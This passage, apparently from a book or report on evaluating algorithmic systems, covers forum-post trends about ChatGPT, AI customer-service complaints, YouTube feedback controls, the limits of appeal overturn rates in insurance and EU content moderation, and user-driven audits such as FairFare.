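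For each feature, the researchers calculated its share of each day's posts and averaged the shares over 30 days. They then fitted a line that could bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σⱼ γⱼ max(0, t − τⱼ)

Here λ(t) is the fitted share of posts on day t, β₀ is the starting level, τⱼ is the date of release j, and γⱼ is the change in slope on that date. A positive γⱼ means the trend bent upwards after release j. To see whether a bend depended on a handful of posts, the researchers resampled the posts 100 times and counted the bend as stable if it appeared in at least half of the fits.

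Posts about emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of the forum's posts in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025. Posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both shares began growing faster on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Only 364 posts carry both labels, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about companionship.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues do not claim to have proved that GPT-4o caused the growth. OpenAI introduced other changes at about the same time, including a memory feature in April 2024. The method also assigns every bend in the trend to one of the twelve releases, so it could not identify any other cause. Growth in these posts is also not a measure of growth in harm, since 20% of the posts about therapy but not companionship were also personal stories about ChatGPT's positive impact.

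The posts also can't show how many people use ChatGPT for emotional support. The number of posts on a subject depends on both how many people have the experience and what share of them post about it, and the forum data can't separate the two. That share can change a great deal. Posts about programming declined over the three years, most likely because using ChatGPT to program had stopped being news and programmers had moved to specialised forums. Someone who measured use by counting posts would have concluded that programmers were giving up ChatGPT. Reddit's users are also younger, better educated, and more often male and white than the general population. The data are better than the comments on the AI scribe in one respect, because no small group dominates them. About half of each day's posts on r/ChatGPT come from people posting there for the first time.

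OpenAI has the usage data that the forum lacks, and its economists reported in September 2025 that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, 1,332 posts complained about the change in the week after the release, and at least 406 of them (30.5%) involved emotional engagement. Dai, Garcia and colleagues see this gap as some evidence that such uses matter more than one would expect from their frequency. That seems fair, although it compares a share of messages with a share of complaints, and people who feel they have lost a companion have more reason to post than people whose spreadsheet formulas have got worse.

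The researchers also tested whether anyone could have noticed the trend earlier. Their monitoring method, PuLSE, checks new posts each day and raises an alert when a chosen subject has grown by more than a set margin, here 5%. It keeps the chance of ever raising a false alert on any chosen subject below 10%. When they ran three years of posts through it in order, the first alert about therapy came on 29 October 2024, almost six months before the sycophantic update.

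The researchers had the benefit of hindsight, because they already knew that therapy was a subject worth choosing. When the test used the features the software had learned from the forum's first 16 weeks, it never raised an alert, because those features described later posts about therapy too poorly. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT would have triggered an alert at about the same time as therapy did, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have investigated a rise in gratitude. OpenAI had also discussed emotional reliance in a GPT-4o safety document in August 2024. The posts could therefore have shown that a known concern was growing, which would have been most useful to outsiders who could not see the conversations.

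### What a count of complaints can establish

In 2026, the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American organisation that takes complaints and reviews about companies, published a study of AI in customer service. KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* gives its yearly totals for AI and automation. The percentages show the change from the year before.

| Year | Complaints | Change | Reviews | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
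| 2023 | 22,351 | | 3,840 | |
| 2024 | 25,372 | +14% | 6,061 | +58% |
| 2025 | 33,809 | +33% | 6,631 | +9% |

Complaints rose by 51% in two years, but wider use of AI could explain the increase, as with incident counts. If the number of customers dealing with AI doubled over the same period, complaints per customer fell by about a quarter. Customers may also have become quicker to recognise a chatbot and to mention it, and AI tools have made complaints easier to write. Reviews jumped in 2024 and complaints in 2025, so the two series also differ on when the problem grew.

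The study's main finding was that over 90% of the nearly 20,000 reviews mentioning AI since 2023 were negative. A system that satisfies almost everyone could produce the same figure, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate. Suppose a million customers use a chatbot and 95% of them are satisfied. If one in 100 of the 50,000 dissatisfied customers writes a review that mentions AI, there will be 500 negative reviews. Satisfied customers have little reason to mention what kind of software helped them, so suppose only one in 20,000 does, which makes about 48 positive reviews. Then 91% of the reviews are negative. To learn anything about AI from the percentage, one would need at least the corresponding percentage for reviews that mention human agents.

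The text of the complaints is more useful than the totals. Customers said they could not get a problem solved and then could not reach a person, and many of their complaints concerned online retail and technology companies. A company can act on such complaints without knowing how common the problem is, for example by checking whether its own chatbot ever hands customers over to an employee. The BBB recommends that companies offer this handover after a set time.

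Surveys can reach people who would never write a review. Quad Cities Business' *BBB survey finds consumers have negative sentiment for AI* (2026) describes a HubSpot and SurveyMonkey poll of nearly 16,000 consumers that was cited in the BBB study. In the poll, 82% preferred a human even if the wait was the same. This broadly supports the complaints, but the poll measures preferences, and people can dislike chatbots in principle even if one has never failed them.

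The BBB also counted scam reports connected to AI, which rose from 782 in 2023 to 2,972 in 2025. The study's total of more than 100,000 reports includes scam reports as well as complaints and reviews, although scam reports don't measure the quality of companies' chatbots.

### Do feedback buttons work?

YouTube suggests that viewers can manage their recommendations with controls such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". In *Does This Button Work?*, Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested this claim for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which had run a crowdsourced study of YouTube's recommendations the year before. They used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension.

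The extension randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. For five of them, it added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations. In four of these groups, clicking the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals, such as a dislike. In the fifth, clicking sent nothing. Mozilla compared this group to patients who receive a placebo, because it showed what YouTube would have recommended without the feedback. The sixth group saw no button.

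The researchers paired each rejected video with the recommendations that followed and counted a recommendation as bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the rest. Mozilla's results chapter, *Meager and inadequate*, reports that about 2.3% of pairs in the placebo group were bad. The table gives the effect Mozilla reported for each control and applies it to that baseline of 23 bad pairs per 1,000.

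| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Bad recommendations left per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | about 13 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | about 16 |
| Dislike | 12% | about 20 |
| Not interested | 11% | about 20 |

The last column is only a rough guide because Mozilla calculated the effects from the pairs its assistants had judged, which were not a representative sample. The volunteers were not typical viewers either, but random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair.

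YouTube objected that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. Its spokeswoman Elena Hernandez, quoted in the Washington Examiner, also said that the report ignored how YouTube's systems work. The first objection is somewhat persuasive for the dislike button, because a viewer who dislikes one video about a war may still want to see others, and Mozilla would count those as bad recommendations. It is less persuasive for "Don't recommend channel", which sounds like an instruction to exclude that channel. That control mostly but not always worked, cutting recommendations from the rejected channel from about 0.4% of the total to 0.1%. Mozilla could not rule out that some viewers had gone back to the channel themselves.

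A later test, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), found a much larger effect than Mozilla's 11%. It used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. The "Not interested" button worked best, removing 88% of such recommendations from the homepage on average, but the controls had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. An account that watches one topic and then repeatedly rejects it gives YouTube a far clearer signal than a real viewer who has mixed habits and clicks the button occasionally, which may explain part of the difference. In a survey for the same research, 44% of American users did not know that the button existed.

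Researchers have since extended the method to TikTok's mobile app, where users have complained that "Not Interested" fails to stop potentially damaging videos. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) cautions that a control can have a detectable effect and still do less than users expect. This applies to YouTube too, where the dispute is partly about how much a click should change recommendations.

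Mozilla could use its sixth group, which saw no extra button, to measure how much a channel's design affects its use. YouTube's own controls take at least two clicks from a recommendation, and the extension's button took one. Volunteers with the button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, and those without it 37 times. This difference was not statistically significant because a few people clicked very often. Among volunteers who gave feedback 50 times or fewer, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos. That difference was significant, but selecting people by how much they clicked weakens the comparison. If the effect is real, a company could double the negative feedback it receives by moving a button, with no change in the quality of its recommendations.

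## Appeals against individual decisions as a measure of error

An appeal concerns one identifiable decision and ends in a second judgement that an overseer can compare with the first. If a care worker appeals against a bank's refusal of credit and sends payslips showing that the model recorded too low an income, the reviewer can confirm the error and the bank has the documents that explain it. By contrast, a click on "Not interested" records only a preference, and a company can log a complaint without checking whether the customer was right.

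Organisations that handle many appeals often publish an overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. This rate can be several times higher or lower than the error rate across all decisions, because it covers only the decisions that people chose to appeal.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Suppose two insurers each deny 10,000 requests for treatment, and 1,000 of each insurer's denials are wrong. The reviewers at both make no mistakes, so an appeal succeeds if the denial was wrong and fails otherwise. Of the wrongly denied patients, 20% appeal at insurer A but only 2% at insurer B, perhaps because B's patients are sicker and its form is long. At both insurers, 5% of the rightly denied patients appeal.

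| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals from wrongly denied patients | 200 | 20 |
| Appeals from rightly denied patients | 450 | 450 |
| Overturn rate | 200 of 650 (31%) | 20 of 470 (4%) |
| Share of denials that are wrong | 10% | 10% |

Anyone who ranked the two by overturn rate would think A about seven times worse. In general, if e is the share of denials that are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of wrongly and rightly denied people who appeal, then with perfect review

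overturn rate = e·a₁ / (e·a₁ + (1 − e)·a₂).

The overturn rate equals the error rate only when people who were wrongly denied appeal as often as people who were correctly denied. An insurer knows its overturn rate and its total number of appeals, which gives it two equations for three unknowns (the error rate and each group's appeal rate), so more appeals of the same kind will not determine the error rate.

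Appeals establish a minimum number of errors but barely limit the maximum. At least 200 of A's denials, or 2%, were wrong, as were at least 20 of B's. Nobody has checked the 9,350 denials at A that no one appealed, so the appeals are consistent with any error rate at A from 2% to 95.5%.

The minimum holds only if reviewers never reverse a correct decision. A company may give way because arguing costs more than paying. A reviewer may also see a document that the first decision-maker never had. In that case the denial had the wrong result, because the patient needed the treatment, but the original judgement may have been reasonable given what was in the file. Whether to count it as an error depends on what the overseer wants to know. A faulty model and a confusing form both produce such cases, but they need different fixes.

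Appeals also tend to cover only one kind of mistake. Applicants appeal when a bank refuses them a loan, but not when it grants one they should not have received. The bank learns about those bad loans from defaults. Appeals add information about wrongful refusals, which don't appear in its repayment figures.

### Re-reviewing decisions that nobody appealed

The missing figure is the error rate among unappealed decisions, and an organisation can estimate it by drawing a random sample of them and reviewing each one as if someone had appealed. If reviewers find s wrong decisions in a sample of n, and U of the N denials went unappealed, the estimate is

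e ≈ (overturned appeals + U × s/n) / N.

At insurer A, 800 of the 9,350 unappealed denials are wrong, so a sample of 400 should contain about 34. The estimated error rate is then (200 + 9,350 × 34/400) / 10,000, or 9.9%. At insurer B, the same sample should contain about 41 wrong denials, giving an estimate of 10.0%. The margin of error is wide with samples of this size, and each insurer could say only that its error rate is probably between 7% and 13%. But the estimates would no longer make one insurer look bad and the other good.

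The reviewers need the information that an appeal would have given them. If they looked only at the bank's own files, they would see the income the model had recorded and confirm the refusal, so the bank would have to ask the sampled applicants for payslips. This is still cheaper than the experiment described earlier, lending to a random share of rejected applicants, because no money is at risk. Unlike that experiment, a re-review shows only whether a refusal followed the bank's own criteria, not whether the applicant would have repaid.

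### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of eligible people now choose a Medicare Advantage plan from a private insurer. Nearly all members need prior authorization for some services, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives the care.

The most complete annual figures are in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF, a health research organisation, found that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%) in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

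The 80.7% overturn rate has led to much criticism of insurers, some of it deserved, but it cannot serve as an error rate because it covers only the denials that were appealed. About 470,000 denials were appealed and about 380,000 of those were overturned, which is 9% of all denials. Another 2% were upheld on appeal. The remaining 88.5% were not appealed, so nobody reviewed them.

Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, yet insurers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials in every year. If people had appealed only the strongest cases in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the overturn rate should have fallen. The rate stayed high, which suggests that there are more winnable cases among the denials nobody contests, although the mix of denials may also have changed.

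According to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026), the Office of the Inspector General found that 13% of Medicare Advantage denials met the coverage criteria of original, government-run Medicare. That finding predates a 2023 rule that forbids plans to be stricter than original Medicare, so it can't be applied directly to 2024. But unlike the overturn rate, it is a share of denials, and it is much closer to the 9% minimum than to 80.7%.

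Original Medicare requires prior authorization for a few services. KFF reports that in 2022 people appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For medical equipment such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of those appeals. Perhaps people appealed equipment denials only when they had very good cases. The government's reviewers may also have made more mistakes about equipment, and the appeals alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

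A federal rule now makes insurers publish some of these percentages, so data exist for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers only the largest insurers and, for appeals, only non-urgent requests. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that were appealed. The 67% isn't comparable with the earlier 80.7%, because the two analyses cover different insurers and requests. The rule doesn't require insurers to give the number of appeals, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

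In the same data, insurers overturned a smaller share of appealed denials in Medicaid plans, which mainly serve people on low incomes (47%), and in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace (43%). When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, but the other two programmes have no such step. The inspector general's office has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage plans consider first appeals more carefully. If so, some of their high overturn rate reflects better reviewing.

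Paperwork problems also account for some successful appeals. Kerri Balbone, an executive at a large Illinois medical practice, told Bloomberg that about 60% of her practice's successful appeals concerned administrative errors such as missing records, while the other 40% involved clinical discussions. Appeal results can also understate error. *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries the Bloomberg analysis, reports that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas refused several times to pay for a liver transplant for Amy Smith, a teacher with bile duct cancer, before approving it. If she had given up after an early refusal, her case would have looked like a correct denial.

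Smith had help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters. If such services spread, appeals will become easier to write and more people will file them. The overturn rate could then rise or fall without any change in how insurers decide.

### What the record shows about algorithmic denials

KFF's figures combine requests that insurers reviewed using AI with requests that people handled alone, and nobody outside the companies can separate them. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. The 2023 rule already requires plans to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and bars them from relying on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances.

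The strongest claims about algorithmic denials are allegations. In Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, a class action that began in 2023, the plaintiffs say that the insurer used a model called nH Predict to cut short payment for nursing care, and that the model is wrong 90% of the time. The 90% is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reversed. The plaintiffs also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Even if both numbers are right, reviewers found errors in 0.18% of denials and never checked almost all the others. UnitedHealth denies using the model to make coverage decisions. In 2025 the court let part of the case proceed, without finding that the model was inaccurate.

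The inspector general's 13% figure is a finding, but it covers insurers' denials in general. To learn whether a model wrongly denies care more often than people do, someone would have to re-review random samples of denials by each.

### Appeals against content moderation in the EU

Social media platforms decide far more cases than insurers, and software makes many of the decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users two ways to contest these decisions. They can complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20, and the platform must review its decision. They can also go to a certified independent body under Article 21, though its decisions do not bind the platform. Both routes are also open to people who reported a post that the platform then left up, so these appeals can reveal mistaken approvals as well as mistaken removals.

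Users contested 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Comparing platforms was difficult until early 2026 because they reported in different formats, with different labels and categories. They then had to start using a common template, according to the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026).

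In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard compiled the new reports of the largest platforms for the second half of 2025. The platforms that disclosed outcomes had decided 45.3 million internal complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of them, an average of widely differing rates.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
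| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |

Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA to a self-graded error rate, but the YouTube figure shows why even that description overstates what it measures. YouTube also imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints", over 90% of the total for all these platforms. If it receives unusually many baseless complaints, its reversal rate will be low however well or badly it moderates. Its reviewers may equally be too strict in judging complaints, and the report is consistent with either explanation.

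The minimum is also tiny compared with the number of decisions. According to InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026), platforms reported more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025. If they made about as many in the second half, the 17.7 million reversals amount to about 0.2% of decisions.

The comparison is less lopsided for TikTok. It removed 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. Those reversals equal 46.2% of the complaints but only about 6% of the number of removals. The 6% is rough because complaints can also concern suspended accounts and posts that TikTok left up.

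Platforms do much worse before the independent bodies. In Maynard's data, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes and found against the platform in 85.5% of them. The Commission's figure for the first half of the same year was 52%, and moderation is unlikely to have deteriorated that much in six months.

Overturn rates can overstate platform error because many rulings involve no review of the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger appeals bodies, asks the platform for the disputed post and may decide for the user by default if nothing arrives within 30 days. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers 10,285 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, of which 7,378 were defaults. If defaults count as overturned, platforms lost 88% of all cases, but they lost 59% of the 2,907 cases in which the centre's staff saw the content. Most defaults came from appeals against account suspensions, which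 the centre began to accept in June 2025.

Even the 59% comes from a selected set of cases, because users chose what to dispute and platforms may be more willing to send a post when they expect to win. For account suspensions, platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 cases and lost about a third. The centre also judges decisions against the platform's own rules, so an overturn means that the platform misapplied a rule, but not that the rule was good.

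User Rights, a body in Berlin, has the same difficulty. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that where User Rights needed restricted content from the platform, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and have an interest in showing that such bodies are needed, but they disclose this gap openly.

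The ease of appealing affects all these numbers. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's mechanism for challenging moderation decisions does not comply with the DSA. If the finding stands, a low number of appeals at Meta would be poor evidence that its users are satisfied.

### The right to contest a decision and to an explanation

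Outside social media, the main European right to challenge an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It lets people refuse to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law permits it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) still gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to give her side and to contest the decision.

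A bank might try to avoid the article's requirements by having an employee approve every refusal. The EU's Court of Justice has made this harder in cases about credit scores. If the score effectively decides the matter, an employee's signature does not necessarily count as real human involvement (Dziennik.pl, 2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The system must be listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It need not hand over source code, but saying only that a statistical model was involved would not be enough.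 This right is separate from a complaint to a regulator under Article 85, which need not change the decision.

The EU has postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Dziennik.pl's article implies that people can't use Article 86 until then either, and points them to the GDPR and to consumer, credit and employment law in the meantime.

An explanation would change who appeals. A care worker who learns that the model put her income at half its real level knows she has a case and which document to send, while an applicant whose debts really are too high learns that an appeal is probably pointless. Suppose better explanations at insurer A raised the appeal rate to 40% among people wrongly denied and cut it to 2% among people rightly denied. The overturn rate would rise from 31% to 69% (400 of 580 appeals), even though the insurer made the same number of mistakes. A regulator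 that punished high overturn rates would therefore give insurers a reason to explain less.

### Reviewers who defer to the first decision

The example so far assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Real reviewers usually see the first decision, and often the score behind it, before they form a view. They are subject to automation bias, as are the staff who use the system every day. They may also work for the organisation that would have to pay if an appeal succeeded.

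If insurer A's reviewers noticed only half of the wrong denials, 100 of 650 appeals would succeed and the overturn rate would drop to 15%. The minimum would still be valid, though less informative. Random re-review would be affected more, because it depends on the same reviewers. Those reviewers would find 17 wrong denials in the sample of 400 instead of 34, and the insurer would estimate its error rate at 5% when it is really 10%.

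One remedy is to hide the original output. This is difficult with a real appeal, because the patient's letter reveals the decision, but easy with a random sample. The organisation can mix denied cases with approved ones, remove the scores and decisions, and ask reviewers to decide each case from scratch. Reviewers also need a source of information other than the model. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had the county's own records, which may be why they corrected so many wrong scores.

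The organisation can also test the reviewers by including cases whose right answer it already knows. If they catch 50 of 100 planted wrong denials and never reverse a right one, it can divide the 5% estimate by 0.5 and get back to 10%. The planted cases have to be about as hard as the real ones, because if the planted errors are obvious, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the organisation will correct its estimate by too little.

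## Audits carried out by users, workers and communities

A person who wins an appeal against one decision still doesn't know how the system treated anyone else. In a participatory audit, users, workers or members of an affected community, usually working together, design or carry out a test of the system. For example, several care workers whom the bank refused could meet through their union, check their refusal letters against their payslips, and ask colleagues who earn the same amount from a single employer what the bank told them. A complaint form might collect the same refusals, but only one at a time and only through questions the bank had chosen.

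Participants' control over these audits varies widely. In many crowdsourced audits, volunteers supply data and researchers do the rest. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) contrasts these volunteers with people who audit a system during everyday use and have to lead the investigation themselves.

### Twitter's cropping algorithm

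Informal audits of this kind are called everyday algorithm auditing, a term that Dai and colleagues credit to 2021 research by Hong Shen and colleagues. An audit starts when somebody notices a system behaving oddly and tells other people. Together they suggest and test explanations, and sometimes the company then changes the system.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a Canadian academic, posted screenshots on Twitter to show that Zoom's virtual background had erased the head of a black colleague. Twitter's preview of the picture showed only Madland, who is white. At the time, Twitter used a model to predict which part of a picture people would look at first, and cropped the preview around it. Other users then tested the model with tall pictures that had Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other. They swapped the two men's positions and then their ties, and the preview still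 showed McConnell. Some also tried cartoon characters and dogs.

Swapping the faces' positions ruled out a simple bias towards the top of the picture. But users had reason to share striking results and ignore dull ones. When one researcher ran 92 pairs of faces through Twitter's preview tool, it picked the black face more often than the white one. Twitter's own larger analysis, published in May 2021, found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white faces and 8% in favour of women. The users had therefore found a real disparity, though a much smaller one than the viral examples suggested. Twitter stopped cropping most photos in its phone apps.

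Only some participants in a user-driven audit run tests. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) examined posts from four cases and found that others spread the results, added context or pressed the company and the authorities to respond. Some of these audits have led large technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it. The method probably looks more effective than it is, because researchers mostly study audits that became famous. Dai and colleagues point out that Shen's account also rests on cases that were already high-profile. Nobody knows how many well-founded suspicions received little attention and were dropped.

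### How people search for harmful behaviour

*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how people look for harmful behaviour in systems such as image search. People's own experience of social bias strongly influenced what they searched for and how they interpreted the results. For example, a nurse who is tired of people assuming that all nurses are women may think of searching for pictures of nurses, which may not occur to an engineer employed to test the same system.

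Users' own experiences shape what they search for, which helps explain how they find problems that experts miss but also gives them blind spots. DeVos and colleagues found that participants also relied on second-hand knowledge and had the usual cognitive biases. Having several people interpret results together proved invaluable, since one person might recognise a harm that another had taken for an ordinary result. The mix of people probably matters more than the number, because ten auditors with similar lives are likely to run similar searches.

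### End-user audits with IndieLabel

A few searches can show that a fault exists, but a developer will want to know how many outputs it affects. For *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues built IndieLabel, a web tool that lets people without technical training investigate a system across many outputs. They tried it on Perspective API, a widely used model that scores how toxic a comment is.

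A participant begins by rating the toxicity of about twenty comments. The tool predicts her ratings for the rest, since rating a collection of 100,000 comments at ten seconds each would take her nearly 280 hours. It uses collaborative filtering, the technique shopping sites use to guess what a customer will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. The tool finds annotators who gave similar ratings to the same comments and uses their ratings of other comments to estimate hers.

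The tool then compares her predicted ratings with Perspective's scores and shows her the topics where they differ most. She reads the comments behind a difference, decides whether she really disagrees with the model, and collects examples. Her audit report consists of a claim about the model's behaviour, the comments that support it, and an explanation for the developer.

Seventeen people without technical training tested Perspective. They found problems that formal audits had already identified, and others that had received little attention. Perspective tended to miss veiled hate, which perpetuates a stigma without using offensive words. It also too often flagged slurs that members of the insulted group had reclaimed.

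The reading step matters because the predicted ratings are guesses, and a prediction error could look like a fault in Perspective. Even a real disagreement does not prove the model wrong. Two members of the same community may disagree about a reclaimed slur, and the developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow. The method also depends on records of how individual annotators rated each item, and outsiders rarely have anything similar for a system such as the bank's loan model.

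### RegretsReporter and YouTube

Before its 2022 button experiment, Mozilla ran a crowdsourced study in which volunteers installed a browser extension, RegretsReporter, and used it to report any YouTube video they regretted watching. The volunteers decided for themselves what counted as a regret. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them, about 4%, submitted 3,362 reports.

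In its 2021 report, Mozilla found that YouTube had recommended 71% of the videos volunteers reported. That figure means little by itself, because a YouTube executive had said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70% of viewing time. Mozilla's comparison of reporting rates is more informative. Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, although some difference is to be expected because people usually want to see the videos they search for. The reporting rate was also 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language, perhaps because YouTube moderates other languages less well or because the volunteers in those countries differed from the rest.

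Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos should not have been on YouTube, or should not have been recommended, under the site's own guidelines. YouTube's reporting form asks which rule a video breaks, so it would have been poorly suited to most of the others.

It is hard to show that the study changed anything at YouTube. About 200 of the reported videos had disappeared by the time Mozilla published its results, but Mozilla could not show that its volunteers were the reason. YouTube said it had already made more than 30 changes over the previous year to reduce recommendations of harmful videos.

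### FairFare and ride-hailing pay

Uber and Lyft drivers had a more definite suspicion, that the companies were keeping too much of each fare. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a drivers' union in Colorado. In 2023 the union had backed a pay transparency bill, which failed. Some organisers thought legislators had found the companies' lobbyists more authoritative because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

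The drivers first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but each offer appears for only 15 to 30 seconds, often while the driver is on the road. An organiser suggested the "take rate" instead, the share of the passenger's payment that the company keeps. To measure it, the researchers proposed that drivers display a code that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. The drivers objected that a passenger might complain and Uber might then remove them from the app. The researchers switched to Argyle, a service that retrieves pay records from a driver's account with her permission. They checked its figures by taking rides in which one of them drove and another paid.

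For each ride they calculated

take rate = platform fees / (passenger's price − tips) × 100.

The union recruited 45 drivers, who supplied data on 76,625 Uber rides from 2017 to 2024. Uber's average take rate was 30%. It peaked at about 44% around 2021–22 and fell to about 24% in 2024. Before seeing their own results, drivers guessed on average that Uber took 55% and thought 21% would be fair. Uber's actual take rate for those who answered was 33%.

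The 30% average is probably too high for all rides, because the researchers excluded rides on which Uber's fee was negative, for instance because of a passenger discount. An Uber executive later told Colorado legislators that about a quarter of the company's rides in the state lose money. If those rides had an average take rate of −10% and the rest averaged 30%, the overall average would be 20%. But some of them may lose money because of costs such as insurance, not negative fees, so the overstatement could be much smaller.

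The comparison between airport rides and others also depends on which average is used. The most common take rate was higher for airport rides (28.5% against 27.2%), which the researchers interpreted as Uber keeping more of the fare. But the mean take rate for airport rides was 29%, slightly below the mean for all rides.

### What followed in Colorado

In June 2024 the governor signed a transparency bill. Since February 2025, companies such as Uber and Lyft have had to show on one screen, after each ride, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. The law sets no maximum take rate or minimum pay. According to Westword's *Uber Claims Transparency Law Complicates Rides and Takes Away Driver Perks*, Lyft complied with almost no extra difficulty for users, while Uber complained that the required text was excessive and unfairly made it look greedy.

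FairFare's contribution is uncertain. According to the 2025 preprint, organisers reported that it had helped influence the bill's language and passage. In the 2026 journal version, Calacci and colleagues mention only an influence on "state-level advocacy". The evidence is an interview with two union officials, who wanted to keep working with the researchers and hardly criticised the tool. They did say the data made them better prepared for negotiations, which seems plausible.

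They mostly used individual rides on which Uber had kept 80% or more. Uber's average share was less helpful because it was lower than drivers had expected. Schwarz (2025), in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, reports that take rates on single rides varied from 10% to 80%, which makes it hard for drivers to predict their income. A few extreme rides are good evidence for a law that requires companies to disclose these figures, but much weaker evidence for one that fixes drivers' share, because the effect of fixing it depends on the whole range of rides.

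Legislators considered such a law in 2026, which would have guaranteed drivers at least 80% of each fare after certain fees. A Senate committee rejected it by six votes to three, according to TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* (2026). Uber had argued that it would have to double its prices, and opponents cited research in which higher pay rates in Seattle reduced demand and left drivers earning less. The share that drivers receive was also in dispute. The article mentions studies in which drivers kept an average of 40% of fares, but in FairFare's data, which go back further, base pay was about 55% of the average customer charge.

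In Britain, Uber drivers can use data-protection law to request their records from the company. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues worked with drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. They compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which its share varies from trip to trip. Afterwards, pay was lower and less predictable, drivers waited longer for jobs, and Uber's median share was higher; its share reached 50% on some trips. Comparing the two periods removes any fixed difference between the volunteers and other drivers, but it would still mislead if drivers whose pay had fallen were quicker to volunteer, or if something else, such as a growing number of drivers, had lengthened the waits.

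### Bias bounties

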